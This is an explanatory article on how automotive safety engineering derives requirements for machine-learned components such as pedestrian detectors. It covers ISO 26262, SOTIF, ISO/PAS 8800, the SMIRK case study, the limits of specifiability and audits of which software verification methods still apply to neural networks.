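# Training data and partial specifications as substitutes for complete requirements in machine learning

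## How safety requirements work and what a learned component is

In safety engineering, a requirement is a written statement of what a system must do. Where a software error can injure people, as in cars, aircraft, railways and nuclear plants, engineers write the requirements first, build the software to meet them and then check that it does. Developers who use machine learning to recognise pedestrians cannot work this way, because they cannot write down what every pedestrian looks like. Instead, they collect pictures of pedestrians and let a training procedure derive the software's behaviour from them. The result is a *learned component*, a software part whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from written program rules. Its developers still have to show that it is safe, so they need a substitute for the missing requirements. The candidates are the training data, rules that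 cover part of the behaviour, and statistical targets. Road vehicles are a useful case to study because their safety standards set out what written requirements are for.

### From a hazard to a software requirement

ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard for hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, defines safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk". Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, such as a car that does not brake for a person in its path. A *safety requirement* states what the system, or one part of it, must do to keep a hazard acceptably unlikely.

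Work on safety requirements begins with a hazard analysis and risk assessment. Analysts list the ways a system can fail and pair each hazard with a driving situation, because a failure that is harmless in one place may be deadly in another. The consultancy Kugler Maag gives the example of headlights that go out on a dark, winding country road. For each pairing, the analysts rate the severity of the possible injuries, the exposure (how often the situation arises) and the controllability (whether the driver or somebody else can still prevent the injury). *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (Pandey, Stevens and Liu, 2026) applies these steps to driverless delivery vans in a depot. It identifies eight hazardous events, all of them collisions with a pedestrian, with causes as different as lost brakes, a late trajectory update and a missing emergency stop.

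The analysts then set a *safety goal*, the top-level safety requirement that addresses the hazard. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes how engineers refine this goal into functional requirements, then technical requirements, and finally hardware and software requirements. Roughly, functional requirements specify what the vehicle must do, and technical requirements specify which parts do it and the numerical values they must meet.

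In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published the full safety documentation of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. Their hazard analysis identified two hazards. The system might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake hard for something that isn't a pedestrian, which they call ghost braking. They rated a missed pedestrian as very high in severity but also high in controllability, since the driver can still brake. They rated ghost braking as low in controllability because the driver cannot counteract it.

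From this the team wrote a system safety requirement: SMIRK must start emergency braking if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. This covers both missed pedestrians (the "if") and false detections (the "only if"). A radar tracks objects ahead, and a small program calculates the time to collision. When that time falls below four seconds, the recognition software examines the latest camera image. The recognition software must therefore identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios whenever the radar reports less than four seconds to collision. The team checked this threshold against braking distances. At 70 km/h, the highest speed for which they designed SMIRK, a car covers about 78 metres in four seconds.

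### The V model and the integrity levels

Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software, arranges development in a V. The left arm goes down from the software safety requirements through the architecture and the design of each unit to the code. The right arm goes up through unit tests and integration tests to the test of the finished software against its safety requirements.

Each level gets two kinds of check. In verification, reviewers confirm that the level correctly refines the one above it. In testing, engineers run the software and compare its behaviour with what the corresponding level prescribes. Both checks would be easy for SMIRK's time-to-collision program, which must raise an alert when the time falls below four seconds. In the simplest case, a car driving straight at a standing person, the unit design is a formula that divides distance by closing speed. A reviewer can compare the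 formula with the requirement and the code with the formula. A tester can enter 60 metres and 20 metres per second and expect a result of three seconds and an alert.

A project has *traceability* when documented links run from a hazard through the requirements to the code and its tests, and back again. Engineers collect these links and the test results in a safety case, a written argument that the system is acceptably safe.

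How much of this work a project must do depends on the risk. Salay and Czarnecki summarise the principle behind ISO 26262 as the idea that sufficiently rigorous development reduces the remaining risk from software failure to an acceptable level. The standard therefore focuses mainly on rigour rather than on measuring how often software fails. The *Automotive Safety Integrity Level*, or ASIL, indicates the rigour required, from A (lowest) to D (highest). QM, for "quality management", is below A and means that ordinary quality control is enough. Analysts derive the level from severity, exposure and controllability and assign it to the safety goal, and every requirement under that goal inherits it.

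A higher level calls for more methods, and more demanding ones. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) reproduces the standard's table of ways to handle errors in a software architecture. The table makes no recommendation for or against independent parallel redundancy (two separate implementations side by side) at levels A and B, recommends it at C, and highly recommends it at D.

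An ASIL depends on where a function operates, so the same safety goal can carry different levels. In the depot analysis, one goal requires the sensors installed around the site to detect obstacles in a van's path. Pandey and colleagues rated it QM for vans below 10 mph in areas with restricted access for people. The rating rose to A at 10 to 25 mph, and to C once pedestrians could walk anywhere. Even then, they rated the goal for the van's own obstacle detection no higher than B, because they counted the on-board emergency brake as providing some controllability.

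### Which standard covers what

A car can fail to brake for a person because something broke, or because nothing broke but the software did not recognise the person, and different standards apply to the two cases.

ISO 26262 covers faults such as a dead camera, a memory error or a programming bug. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) expressly excludes a system's nominal performance, meaning how well it does its job when it has no faults. The series is based on the assumption that the intended function is safe, and it deals with departures from that function.

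ISO 21448 covers the other case. It addresses the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which ISO (2022) defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies". An insufficiency can be a gap in the specification, such as an uncommon road sign that nobody listed, or a technical limit, such as a sensor's short range. One example in the standard is an emergency braking system that misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead. The introduction lists machine learning as a technology for which such causes are particularly relevant, and a detector that misses a pedestrian despite having no fault is a clear SOTIF case.

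Neither standard was originally written as a guide to building learned components. In *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field in November 2024 and found that automotive safety standards addressed data far less explicitly than general AI standards did. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), followed in December. It tailors and extends both older standards for AI elements, with whole clauses on deriving AI safety requirements and on datasets. Hazard analysis is still done under the older standards, and ISO/PAS 8800 applies once that analysis has led to a safety requirement for an AI system. ISO considers it impossible to set detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low risk, because applications vary so widely and the technology changes so fast, so it asks each project to build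 its own safety argument.

ISO has marked ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and Part 3 of ISO 26262 for revision. On 7 October 2026 it also registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, a volume of definitions and concepts for a planned ISO 8800 series.

### Supervised learning and the pedestrian detector

The recognition software in SMIRK contains a pedestrian detector, and this kind of detector will be the running example. It takes a camera image and outputs rectangles, called bounding boxes, each with a label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. SMIRK uses a version of YOLO, a widely used family of detectors in which a single neural network produces all of these outputs in one pass. YOLO divides the image into a grid, predicts boxes and scores for each cell, and discards duplicate boxes.

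Developers produce such a detector by *supervised learning*. They collect labelled examples, which are inputs paired with the correct output. Here, the inputs are images and the labels give the position of every pedestrian. The network is a long series of arithmetic operations with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. During training, an algorithm runs an image through the network, compares the resulting boxes with the labels, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the mismatch. It repeats this many times over the whole collection, without anyone writing rules about heads, legs or coats.

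A network can do well on its training examples because it has fitted details of those images, such as a particular background, that are irrelevant elsewhere. Engineers call this *overfitting* and guard against it by dividing the data into three parts. The algorithm uses the *training set* to adjust the network's weights. Developers use the *validation set* to compare versions of the network and choose among them. They keep the *test set* out of both activities so that it gives a fairer estimate of performance on new images.

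Borg and colleagues took this separation further than usual. They ran 616 scenarios with each of their simulator's eight pedestrian figures, varying the walking speed, direction and position. Three figures appeared in the development data, which covered training and validation, and two others in the developers' internal test set. The remaining three, a woman in business clothes, a child and a construction worker, appeared only in the verification data, which the team reserved for an independent test before release. A network that had merely fitted the look of the three training figures could not do well on that test. However, all eight figures came from the same simulator, so the test provides little evidence about performance on real streets.

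The basic result of a test is an *error rate*, the share of outputs that are wrong. A pedestrian detector can make two kinds of error, which correspond to SMIRK's two hazards. A false negative is a person without a box, and a false positive is a box without a person. Some errors will remain, and Salay and colleagues advise designers to assume that a learned component will periodically fail. They also caution that a measured error rate is a statistical estimate. Even an exact rate would describe performance over an unlimited stream of inputs, while a real car receives a finite number and may perform worse.

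A reviewer can look for errors in a conventional program by reading its code, but a trained network has no comparable text. Salay and Czarnecki contrast neural networks, whose weights don't stand for things people have names for, with a Bayesian network for weather prediction, whose parts represent things such as temperature or type of precipitation. Retraining a neural network, even on the same data, can also produce quite different weights with similar behaviour, which makes it hard to reuse an earlier safety assessment. According to Ullrich and colleagues, the assumptions that a programmer would have written down are only implicit in the network's architecture and training data.

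### The missing level

The requirements for SMIRK's time-to-collision program extend to the bottom of the V, but those for its pedestrian detector stop one level short. "Identify pedestrians" is a sound requirement, and engineers can trace it up to the hazard of the car not braking. The level below should contain a *complete specification*, which defines the correct output for every permitted input. For the detector, it would state which of all possible camera images contain a pedestrian, and exactly where. Developers have no such specification, and there are reasons to doubt that anyone could write one.

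ISO 26262 assumes that each level is completely specified and that engineers can verify it against the level above. Without the lowest level of specification, a reviewer has nothing detailed enough to check the network against. A tester knows the right answer for labelled images but has no rule for determining it for others. The trace from hazard to implementation ends at a network whose behaviour no written requirement fully describes, so many of the methods the standard prescribes lack the specification they depend on.

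Developers use three substitutes for complete requirements, usually in combination. A *partial specification* is a constraint that all inputs and outputs must satisfy but that leaves some outputs open. For example, Salay and colleagues propose the rule that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, which can expose a false positive but cannot determine whether a six-foot shape is a person. *Dataset requirements* specify what the training, validation and test data must contain and how they are labelled. One of SMIRK's dataset requirements is to include images of crossing pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres. A *performance target* is a required rate of correct or incorrect outputs under stated conditions, such as SMIRK's limit of 7% on the detector's false negative rate within 50 metres.

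## Deciding whether a task can be specified

Developers need these substitutes only if they cannot write a complete specification. Salay and colleagues argued that they cannot, at least for pedestrian recognition. They took this argument from *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* (Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues, 2012), a paper by engineers at the testing company TÜV SÜD and the car supplier Bosch, and added a reason from psychology.

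### What samples leave open

Spanfelner and colleagues start with how engineers refine requirements from one level of the V model to the next. For example, an engineer might refine the safety goal that a car must not activate its emergency brake unintentionally into the requirement that the car must not brake if it detects no obstacle. This step depends on an assumption about what "unintentionally" means, and the next will need one about what an obstacle is. They call the knowledge behind such a step a *deductive model*. For anti-lock brakes and stability control, physics provides models good enough for engineers to derive complete technical specifications.

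For object recognition, the model is *underspecified*. Engineers know that images are related to correct classifications, but they have only samples of that relation. Thousands of hours of classified driving would still cover a tiny share of all possible situations. Developers therefore tune a general-purpose function, such as a neural network, until it fits the samples, without knowing in advance whether it will be right in other situations. The paper illustrates the danger with a straight line that fits a few points well enough, even though the points come from a sine wave, which a line cannot follow whatever its slope.

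When the samples are the only specification, software that handles them all correctly satisfies that specification even if it violates the safety goal on the road. Spanfelner and colleagues call the samples a partial specification, but this uses the term loosely, because each sample specifies the answer for only one input.

This argument would apply to any relation too complicated to write down. Spanfelner and colleagues maintain that better sensors and faster computers will never remove the weakness, because no model can completely interpret and predict what other road users do. They make no claim about the concept of a pedestrian.

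### Rules and examples in human categories

Salay and colleagues observe that a car has to move around in a human world, so it must recognise the categories that people use. They cite evidence that rules capture such categories only partially and that examples must supply the rest. This suggests to them that such tasks may require machine learning.

*A Probabilistic View of Language* (Giora, 1991) traces the classical view of concepts back to Aristotle. On this view, all members of a category share a set of properties that defines it. Smith and Medin (1981) use the square as an example. Any closed figure with four equal sides and equal angles is a square, and every square has these features. If "pedestrian" could be defined in the same way, engineers could, with enough time, write a specification for it.

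One of the books Giora was reviewing, George Lakoff's *Women, Fire, and Dangerous Things* (1987), was part of the research that challenged the classical view. Lakoff built on work from the 1970s by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who found that many categories have a prototype structure, meaning that people treat some members as better examples than others (Evans and Green, 2006). A walking adult is presumably a better example of a pedestrian than a toddler in a pushchair.

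The study that Salay and colleagues cite, Rouder and Ratcliff's *Comparing Exemplar- and Rule-Based Theories of Categorization* (2006), is narrower. It reviewed experiments on whether people sort things by applying an abstract rule or by comparing them with remembered examples. Participants used rules when the items were easy to confuse and remembered examples when they were distinct. Rouder and Ratcliff propose that people begin with rules, gradually learn which features separate the items, and can then classify new items from stored examples without the rules.

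This is good evidence that people use examples, but weak evidence that there is no rule an engineer could write down. *Ignore Similarity If You Can*, a paper on how remembered examples interfere with rules, describes experiments in which participants received some examples and a rule that predicted the category perfectly. They still attended to how closely new items resembled the examples, even when this led them to the wrong answer. *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences* describes a task that every participant could learn either from colour patterns or from a rule about spatial relations. Those who tended to learn from examples picked up the colour patterns regardless of the order of the items, while those who tended to look for rules found the spatial rule when items from the same category mostly came one after another.

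### Three claims about pedestrians

Someone who calls pedestrian recognition unspecifiable may mean that nobody has written a definition of a pedestrian, that no usable rule exists in terms of pixels, or that people disagree about who is a pedestrian. These claims need different evidence, and some are better supported than others.

One example is enough to show that somebody has written a definition, and everyday-language definitions of "pedestrian" exist. People who label street scenes work from a guide, and *Ambiguous Annotations* (Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues, 2024) describes what such guides commonly contain. A person who is walking or standing is a pedestrian, and a person riding a bicycle or scooter is a rider. Somebody pushing a bicycle is therefore a pedestrian. A cyclist waiting at a traffic light fits neither description well, so a widely used rule counts anyone with at least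 one foot on the ground as a pedestrian. Rahimi, Guo and colleagues (2019) want to go further and extract a universally accepted benchmark for hard-to-specify concepts such as "pedestrian", which developers could use to find gaps in a dataset.

Such definitions refer to feet and bicycles, but a detector receives numbers. A colour image of only 100 by 100 pixels consists of 30,000 numbers between 0 and 255, and the number of possible images has more than 72,000 digits. *CAMUS* (2019), which proposes specifying vision systems with the help of simulators, explains that a rule at this level is hard to find because few of these arrays make sense as pictures and nobody can describe which ones do. Stating that a system detected every pedestrian also requires knowing whether the image contains pedestrians and where. A method that could extract this from the image without error would already solve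 the original problem.

Rules in terms of pixels do exist, since a trained network is itself a long formula that gives an answer for every image. But engineers lack a rule to check the network against that people can read, that covers all images, and that deserves more trust than the network. The argument in *CAMUS* makes it plausible that writing such a rule is at least as hard as building a perfect detector, but showing that no such rule is possible would require a proof.

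The proof is easy in one narrow case, where different objects produce identical input. If a camera records exactly the same image of a person and a mannequin in a shop window, no rule that receives only this image can be right both times. Spanfelner and colleagues give a similar example, the dummy cars used in development, which look like real vehicles to a sensor but cause no damage in a collision. More information may help here, such as a second sensor or a video sequence. Salay and Czarnecki suggest using the setting, with a rule that a pedestrian cannot be in a shop window. That rule would be wrong about a window dresser, but a car rarely needs to brake for someone in a shop window.

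Locating pedestrians can be specified for simulated images, because whoever places a pedestrian in the scene knows where it is. *CAMUS* treats the simulator's scene settings as the specification, which therefore covers pedestrians only as that simulator draws them.

To test the claim that people disagree, researchers have to give several people the same images and the same guide, count how often the labels differ, and find out why. Schwirten and colleagues distinguish disagreement caused by the image, because the object is distant, blurred or partly hidden, from disagreement caused by the definition. The mannequin is a problem of the first sort, since people agree on what a mannequin is but fail to recognise one. The label for a cyclist who has stopped at a kerb can depend on a convention even when everything is in plain view.

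A guide can impose a convention, such as the one-foot rule. But the bicycle may hide the foot, so the guide needs another rule for hidden feet, which will have its own doubtful cases. Schwirten and colleagues argue that no finite set of rules will cover every imaginable case. Longer guides also cause errors, because annotators cannot remember all the rules.

Their measurements concern a simpler question, whether an object is a human being at all. Annotators can answer "yes", "no" or that they cannot tell. If *u* is the share who cannot tell and *y* is the share of "yes" among the definite answers, the ambiguity score is

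α = 1 − (1 − u) × |2y − 1|

The score is 0 if the annotators unanimously answer "yes" or "no", and 1 if nobody gives a definite answer. With six "yes", two "no" and two undecided annotators, *u* is 0.2, *y* is 0.75 and the score is 0.6. Schwirten and colleagues used a public dataset, EuroCity Persons, that does not record disagreement between annotators, so they used a model to estimate how a group of annotators would have answered. They cite earlier work showing that these estimates are accurate for this dataset, but the scores do not count disagreement directly and do not cover the choice between pedestrian and rider.

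Disagreement of that kind also matters less for driving than for labelling. A car must not hit a cyclist who has one foot on the ground, however the cyclist is labelled, and it must still avoid people whose images are ambiguous. When Schwirten and colleagues removed objects scoring 0.65 or more from the training data, a smaller share of the detector's outputs were false alarms, but the detector missed slightly more people, especially those who were partly hidden.

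### Objections to the argument

Salay and colleagues concede that "identify pedestrians" can count as a complete high-level requirement. But it is complete only for a reader who already knows what a pedestrian is, and the lower-level requirements are still missing.

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, would specify the car and leave the detector unspecified. They work in formal methods, a field that tries to prove systems correct against mathematical statements of what they should do. They suggest, for example, requiring that a moving car keep a minimum distance from any object. Seshia (2021), in *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, writes this requirement for an emergency braking system as

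G (dist(ego vehicle, object) > Δ)

where G means "at all times", the ego vehicle is the car under test and Δ is the minimum distance. The formula does not mention the neural network. In a simulator, which holds the position of every object, a program can check it automatically. *VERIFAI* (2019), a software toolkit for analysing AI-based systems, tests perception components in this way, as parts of a complete simulated system. The approach also helps engineers to sort errors by their consequences. In the braking example, Seshia shows one misclassification that is of no concern and another that is a real hazard.

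This is a good answer for the car's manufacturer, but a supplier who delivers only the detector still has no statement of what the detector must do. Seshia and colleagues accept that a specification for the learned component would be useful in testing, and think an inexact one, inferred from observed behaviour, could be enough.

Another objection is that ordinary software requirements have gaps too. The best example comes from Spanfelner and colleagues, though it counts against their own case. It is an airbag accident that reached Germany's Federal Court of Justice in 2009. The airbag's designers had represented a crash as acceleration above a certain value in a certain direction. A pothole produced the same acceleration, and the airbag opened and led to an accident. The specification was complete, and no programming error caused the failure. According to Seshia and colleagues, high-quality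 formal specifications are known to be hard to write even where formal verification has succeeded. The talk *Uncertain Requirements, Assurance and Machine Learning* likewise presents machine learning as worsening an existing problem.

A complete specification never guaranteed safety, but it gave engineers something to examine before they built the system. For example, they can work out which accelerations might mean either a crash or a pothole, confirm that the range is small, and set the threshold with the safety goal in mind. With a learned component, the samples leave most of the relation unspecified, and training fills it in later. Spanfelner and colleagues argue that nobody can judge the effect of those gaps in advance, even in theory. I think the difference lies in what engineers can check beforehand, not in whether the requirements are perfect.

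A task that is hard to specify may still be possible to specify, and most of the literature is careful to distinguish difficulty from impossibility. Salay and colleagues write that such functions "may be" unspecifiable, and *VERIFAI* calls a formal specification of perception "extremely difficult, if not impossible". Seshia and colleagues suspect impossibility only for tasks that involve a version of the Turing test, where a machine has to match human judgement. *CAMUS* uses the word "impossible", but for natural images where no simulator is available.

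A project needs to know only whether its own engineers can write an adequate specification for this product, so it does not need a proof that specification is impossible. If they cannot write an adequate one, they should still write as much of it as they can. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues) calls for explicit and concrete safety requirements for this task. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Marsso and colleagues) requires a vision component to cope with the image changes that people can cope with. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins and Shahbeigi, 2025) surveys work of this kind. Models that take verbal descriptions as input do not supply the missing definition, because their training determines which images match the words.

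### Learned components with a known correct output

Engineers can state the correct output for some learned components. ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers computed a large table that assigns a score to each possible manoeuvre, such as a left or right turn, for many combinations of distance, direction and speed of the two aircraft. Because the table takes up a lot of memory, researchers trained neural networks to approximate it. The table defines what a network should output at every entry, so engineers can compare the two directly. They still have to examine what the network does between entries and whether the table itself gives good advice.

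*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that estimates a car battery's state of charge, which is the remaining charge as a percentage of total capacity, from voltage, current and temperature. Conventional methods include counting the charge that flows in and out, inferring the charge from the voltage of a resting battery, and modelling the electrochemistry. Developers have turned to machine learning because the battery's behaviour is nonlinear and varies with temperature, age and rate of discharge. The error in an estimate can be measured in percentage points.

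The dangerous conditions are also easy to describe, so Skoglund and colleagues add a small conventional program that monitors voltage and temperature and can block the network's estimate to prevent the battery from overheating uncontrollably. They warn that unless this monitor can intervene in every kind of network failure, the network itself must still meet some of the safety requirements.

The network's behaviour can be hard to predict even when its output is well defined. The team fixed single bits of the input data at 0 or 1 and compared the resulting estimates with those from intact data. Bits stuck at 0 distorted the temperature readings more than they distorted the other inputs, yet temperature faults affected the estimates least and voltage faults affected them most. The pedestrian detector is also hard to predict, but the battery estimator's engineers can at least say how far an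 estimate is from the truth.

### The decision gate

Salay and Czarnecki make the question of specifiability a formal step, which they call a decision gate, and propose adding it to the software part of ISO 26262 as Req MLIN1. It would require a project to assess whether a programmed component would be acceptable before using machine learning for a safety requirement, and to use programming if so. They prefer programming because learned components are immature, specifications are lacking and trained models are hard to interpret.

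The first step is to try to specify the requirement completely. This is impossible for "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres", because nobody can give the full set of conditions that make something a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki consider "Detect obstacles within 10 metres" specifiable, because engineers can program it with radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) and signal processing. For the battery estimator, the decision depends heavily on what "acceptable" means. Its output is well defined and conventional methods exist, so a project would have to argue that those methods are not accurate enough.

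If a component has several requirements, the team should consider splitting it. For example, a component that must detect both obstacles and pedestrians can be split into a program that detects obstacles and a learned component that detects pedestrians. The team can then apply ISO 26262 in full to the program and confine the uncertainty to the smaller, learned component.

A team can also try to replace a requirement it cannot specify with a stronger one that it can. Every pedestrian is an obstacle, so a car that detects all obstacles within 10 metres also detects all pedestrians in that range. If the purpose is only to avoid hitting people, the stronger requirement is sufficient and the project may not need machine learning.

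SMIRK must brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Braking for every obstacle satisfies the "if" but violates the "only if" when the obstacle is not a pedestrian. Strengthening the requirement this way therefore reduces missed pedestrians but increases ghost braking, the hazard that SMIRK's developers rated as harder for a driver to control.

How serious this drawback is depends on the obstacle. Braking for a wall is acceptable, but Spanfelner and colleagues describe a radar-based emergency brake that could mistake drink cans and gully covers for cars because the radar does not measure height. Such needless braking can cause a collision with the traffic behind. They mention restricting the function to moving objects, but in a pedestrian system that would exclude people who are standing still. A different sensor might solve the problem with cans, but engineers would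 still have to decide which objects justify an emergency stop. A height limit, for instance, would not separate a child from an empty cardboard box.

Strengthening fails completely when the car must know which object is a person. Salay and Czarnecki give the example of a car that must choose which of two obstacles to hit. More commonly, a driver assistance system has to anticipate movement to act in time, and a person at the kerb, unlike a lamp post, may step into the road. A car that treated every lamp post as a possible pedestrian would make little progress through a city.

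This procedure would divide SMIRK into a programmed part, which calculates time to collision, and a learned part, the camera's network, which classifies the object ahead as a person or not. That classification is the only part of the task that nobody can fully specify. The strengthened requirement would be to brake for every object on the radar, but that would cause ghost braking, which the camera and its network are there to avoid.

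When a learned component fails during development, Salay and Czarnecki have the team revisit the decision and ask whether a program could handle the case. For whatever is left to the network, they call for the strongest partial specification the team can write, along with requirements on the dataset, so that the behaviour depends on learning as little as possible.

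## Which ISO 26262 software methods still apply to a learned component

ISO 26262 was written for software that people program, but a team that uses a neural network for part of a task must still follow it when developing the network. Part 6 of the standard lists the expected software methods in tables that rate each method for every integrity level. Some methods suit any software because they only involve running it, while others apply only to program text. Researchers at the University of Waterloo reviewed these tables in 2017 and again in 2018 to find out which methods engineers could still use on a learned component.

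### Two audits of Part 6

In 2017, Salay and colleagues counted 75 techniques in Part 6. Of these, 41 concern the software architecture, or how components fit together, and 34 concern single units. They assessed the 34 unit-level techniques because they assumed that a network would replace single units and that ordinary code would still connect them.

They called a technique directly applicable if engineers could use it unchanged, adaptable if it needed modification, and not applicable if it concerned only code. Error guessing, in which testers try inputs they suspect will cause trouble, is directly applicable. A walk-through, in which people go through the implementation step by step, needs adapting because people cannot read a network the way they read code. The rule against using a variable name for more than one purpose is not applicable because a trained model has nothing equivalent.

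About 40% of the 34 ISO 26262 software techniques (13 or 14) did not apply to a learned component. The share was similar among all techniques, the recommended ones and the highly recommended ones. Directly applicable techniques were more common among those the standard highly recommends, but mostly at the lower integrity levels, where the risk is lower.

In 2018, Salay and Czarnecki widened the audit to every software process requirement in Part 6. They judged how far each one suited supervised learning and proposed changes or new requirements where they found gaps. They counted 83 methods in 16 categories. This is eight more methods than in the earlier count, which presumably left out the eight coding guidelines. The categories for single units again add up to 34 methods.

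They also looked at why methods become unusable, and identified two obstacles. Developers have no complete specification, and people cannot read the trained model.

### How much each obstacle costs

Salay and Czarnecki scored the obstacles separately for verification and for testing, which together make up about half of the 83 methods. For an integrity level *a*, the score is

S(a) = Σ [C(m) × R(m, a)] / Σ R(m, a)

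Both sums run over all methods *m* of one kind, either verification or testing. R(m, a) is 1 if the standard recommends method *m* at level *a* and 2 if the standard highly recommends it. C(m) is 1 if engineers can still use the method under the given condition and 0 otherwise. The final score is the average over levels A to D.

The 2018 audit reprints one of the standard's rating tables, on handling errors in a software architecture. The audit left this table out of its scores because it concerns neither verification nor testing, and all four of its methods work for learned components. The table can still illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose a team has only one network and therefore cannot use independent parallel redundancy.

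| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static recovery, such as repeating a failed step | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Graceful degradation, which gives priority to the most important functions | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Independent parallel redundancy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Correcting codes for data | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total weight | 3 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Weight without redundancy | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| S(a) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

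The average is 0.87. Losing redundancy removes none of the total weight at levels A and B, but a third of it at level D.

The first two rows below give the scores that Salay and Czarnecki calculated for verification and testing. The last row follows from them.

| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, readable implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Specification, unreadable implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |
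| No specification, unreadable implementation | at most 0.26 | at most 0.52 |

Without a specification, engineers lose about half of the methods of each kind. If the implementation is unreadable, they lose three quarters of the verification methods, many of which involve examining it. Testing is barely affected, because it mainly requires running the software. The scores vary little between integrity levels, with standard deviations of at most 0.03.

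A neural pedestrian detector has neither a complete specification nor a readable implementation, and Salay and Czarnecki give no score for that combination. Their scores for components missing only one of the two still provide an upper bound if losing a specification or readability never makes an unusable method usable. Any method that works when both are missing must then also work when only one is missing. The score at each integrity level therefore cannot exceed the smaller of the two known scores. The same is true of the averages, which gives upper bounds of 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing.

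The true values may be lower, because some methods might still apply after either loss alone but not after both. If there are no such methods, the testing score is at least 0.49, since the separate losses of 0.48 and 0.03 can together lower it by at most 0.51. The verification score could still be anywhere between 0 and 0.26.

These bounds apply to a detector with no specification. A partial specification makes some of the lost methods usable again for the behaviour it covers, which is one reason Salay and Czarnecki require teams to write the strongest one they can.

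### From coding rules to branch coverage

Of the software methods in ISO 26262, coding rules apply least to a learned component. Part 6 lists eight topics for coding guidelines, such as naming conventions, and ten design principles, such as limiting the use of pointers and avoiding recursion. These help programmers avoid bugs and keep code readable, but no programmer writes a network's weights, so the rules don't apply to the weights. The rules still apply to the ordinary software that runs the network.

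Salay and colleagues suggest that the standard should state the intent of such rules instead of their details. It could require "accepted clarity increasing" techniques and let developers use whichever ones work for their technology. Salay and Czarnecki apply this idea to model selection. Developers would have to use the most readable type of model that is powerful enough for the task, and justify any less readable choice in the safety case. This may change little for pedestrian detection, because more powerful models are usually harder to read, and a team could justify a deep network by showing that the task needs one.

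Walk-throughs and inspections fail because they depend on people reading the implementation, and a modern network can contain hundreds of millions of weights (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019, *Safely Entering the Deep*). Salay and Czarnecki note that a readable pedestrian detector would be valuable even without a specification, because everyone is an expert at recognising pedestrians and could spot bad logic.

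Reviewers can instead examine explanations of individual decisions. LIME, for example, estimates how much each input feature contributed to a result, and an expert can then judge whether those features were relevant. Reviewers should reject a pedestrian detector that relied on the image's average brightness, even if brightness correlated with pedestrians in the data. Salay and Czarnecki accept such evidence only if the explanation describes what the model actually did. Some tools instead learn to produce the reasons a person might give, which can sound convincing but be unrelated to the network's calculation. Even an accurate explanation covers only one decision, whereas a reviewer reading a program can also work out how it will handle untested inputs.

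Researchers have built formal verification tools that can analyse some neural networks people cannot read and try to prove that a network always has a certain property. But somebody must first state the property mathematically, so the proof can only cover what is in the partial specification.

The lack of a complete specification also limits requirements-based tests to what the partial specification covers. Deciding what counts as a pass is also difficult. Salay and Czarnecki interpret Part 6 to mean that every failed test case is serious at every integrity level, because programmers can eliminate any software error they know about. For hardware, a very low failure rate is acceptable because nobody can prevent all random failures.

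A network is software, but it usually gets some test images wrong, and its developers cannot fix these errors by correcting a faulty line of code. SMIRK's limit of 7% on missed pedestrians would be an odd requirement for a programmed unit. Salay and Czarnecki accept a maximum error rate that depends on the safety requirement and its integrity level. They also require finding out why each test passed or failed, because a network can give the right answer for the wrong reason.

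Boundary value analysis means testing inputs at the edges of a range, where mistakes are common. For SMIRK's time-to-collision program, a tester would try values just above and just below four seconds. Salay and colleagues classified this method as directly applicable because it treats the software as a black box. The 2018 audit adds the condition that a partial specification must be available. This matters because nobody can write down the boundary between images with and without a pedestrian. But testers can use boundaries in the scene description, such as a person at exactly 10 or 100 metres, the limits in one of SMIRK's dataset requirements.

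Fault injection applies to learned components almost unchanged. Engineers deliberately damage a component to see how it behaves and whether the rest of the system can tolerate the fault. In a neural network, they can cut connections or alter weights at random. Skoglund and colleagues applied the same method to the inputs of their battery estimator by holding single bits at a fixed value. Fault injection shows how a network behaves when something is broken, but it shows little about an intact network that fails to recognise a person in a dark coat.

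Back-to-back testing gives the same inputs to a design model, such as a simulation of a controller, and to the code that implements it, then checks that their outputs match. Salay and Czarnecki class this method as not applicable, because developers of a pedestrian detector have no executable design to compare the network with. For ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision avoidance system, developers can compare the network with the original table of scores. If developers compress a trained network to fit a car's computer, they can also compare the compressed version with the original. This would reveal errors introduced by compression, but not errors that both versions share.

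Coverage measures show how much of an implementation the tests have exercised. *Branch coverage*, for example, is the share of paths out of decision points that the tests have taken. An untested branch may contain behaviour that nobody has checked. These measures work badly for a typical neural network because it performs nearly the same sequence of operations on every image. A single image may therefore cover almost all of the code, even if it reveals little about the network's behaviour.

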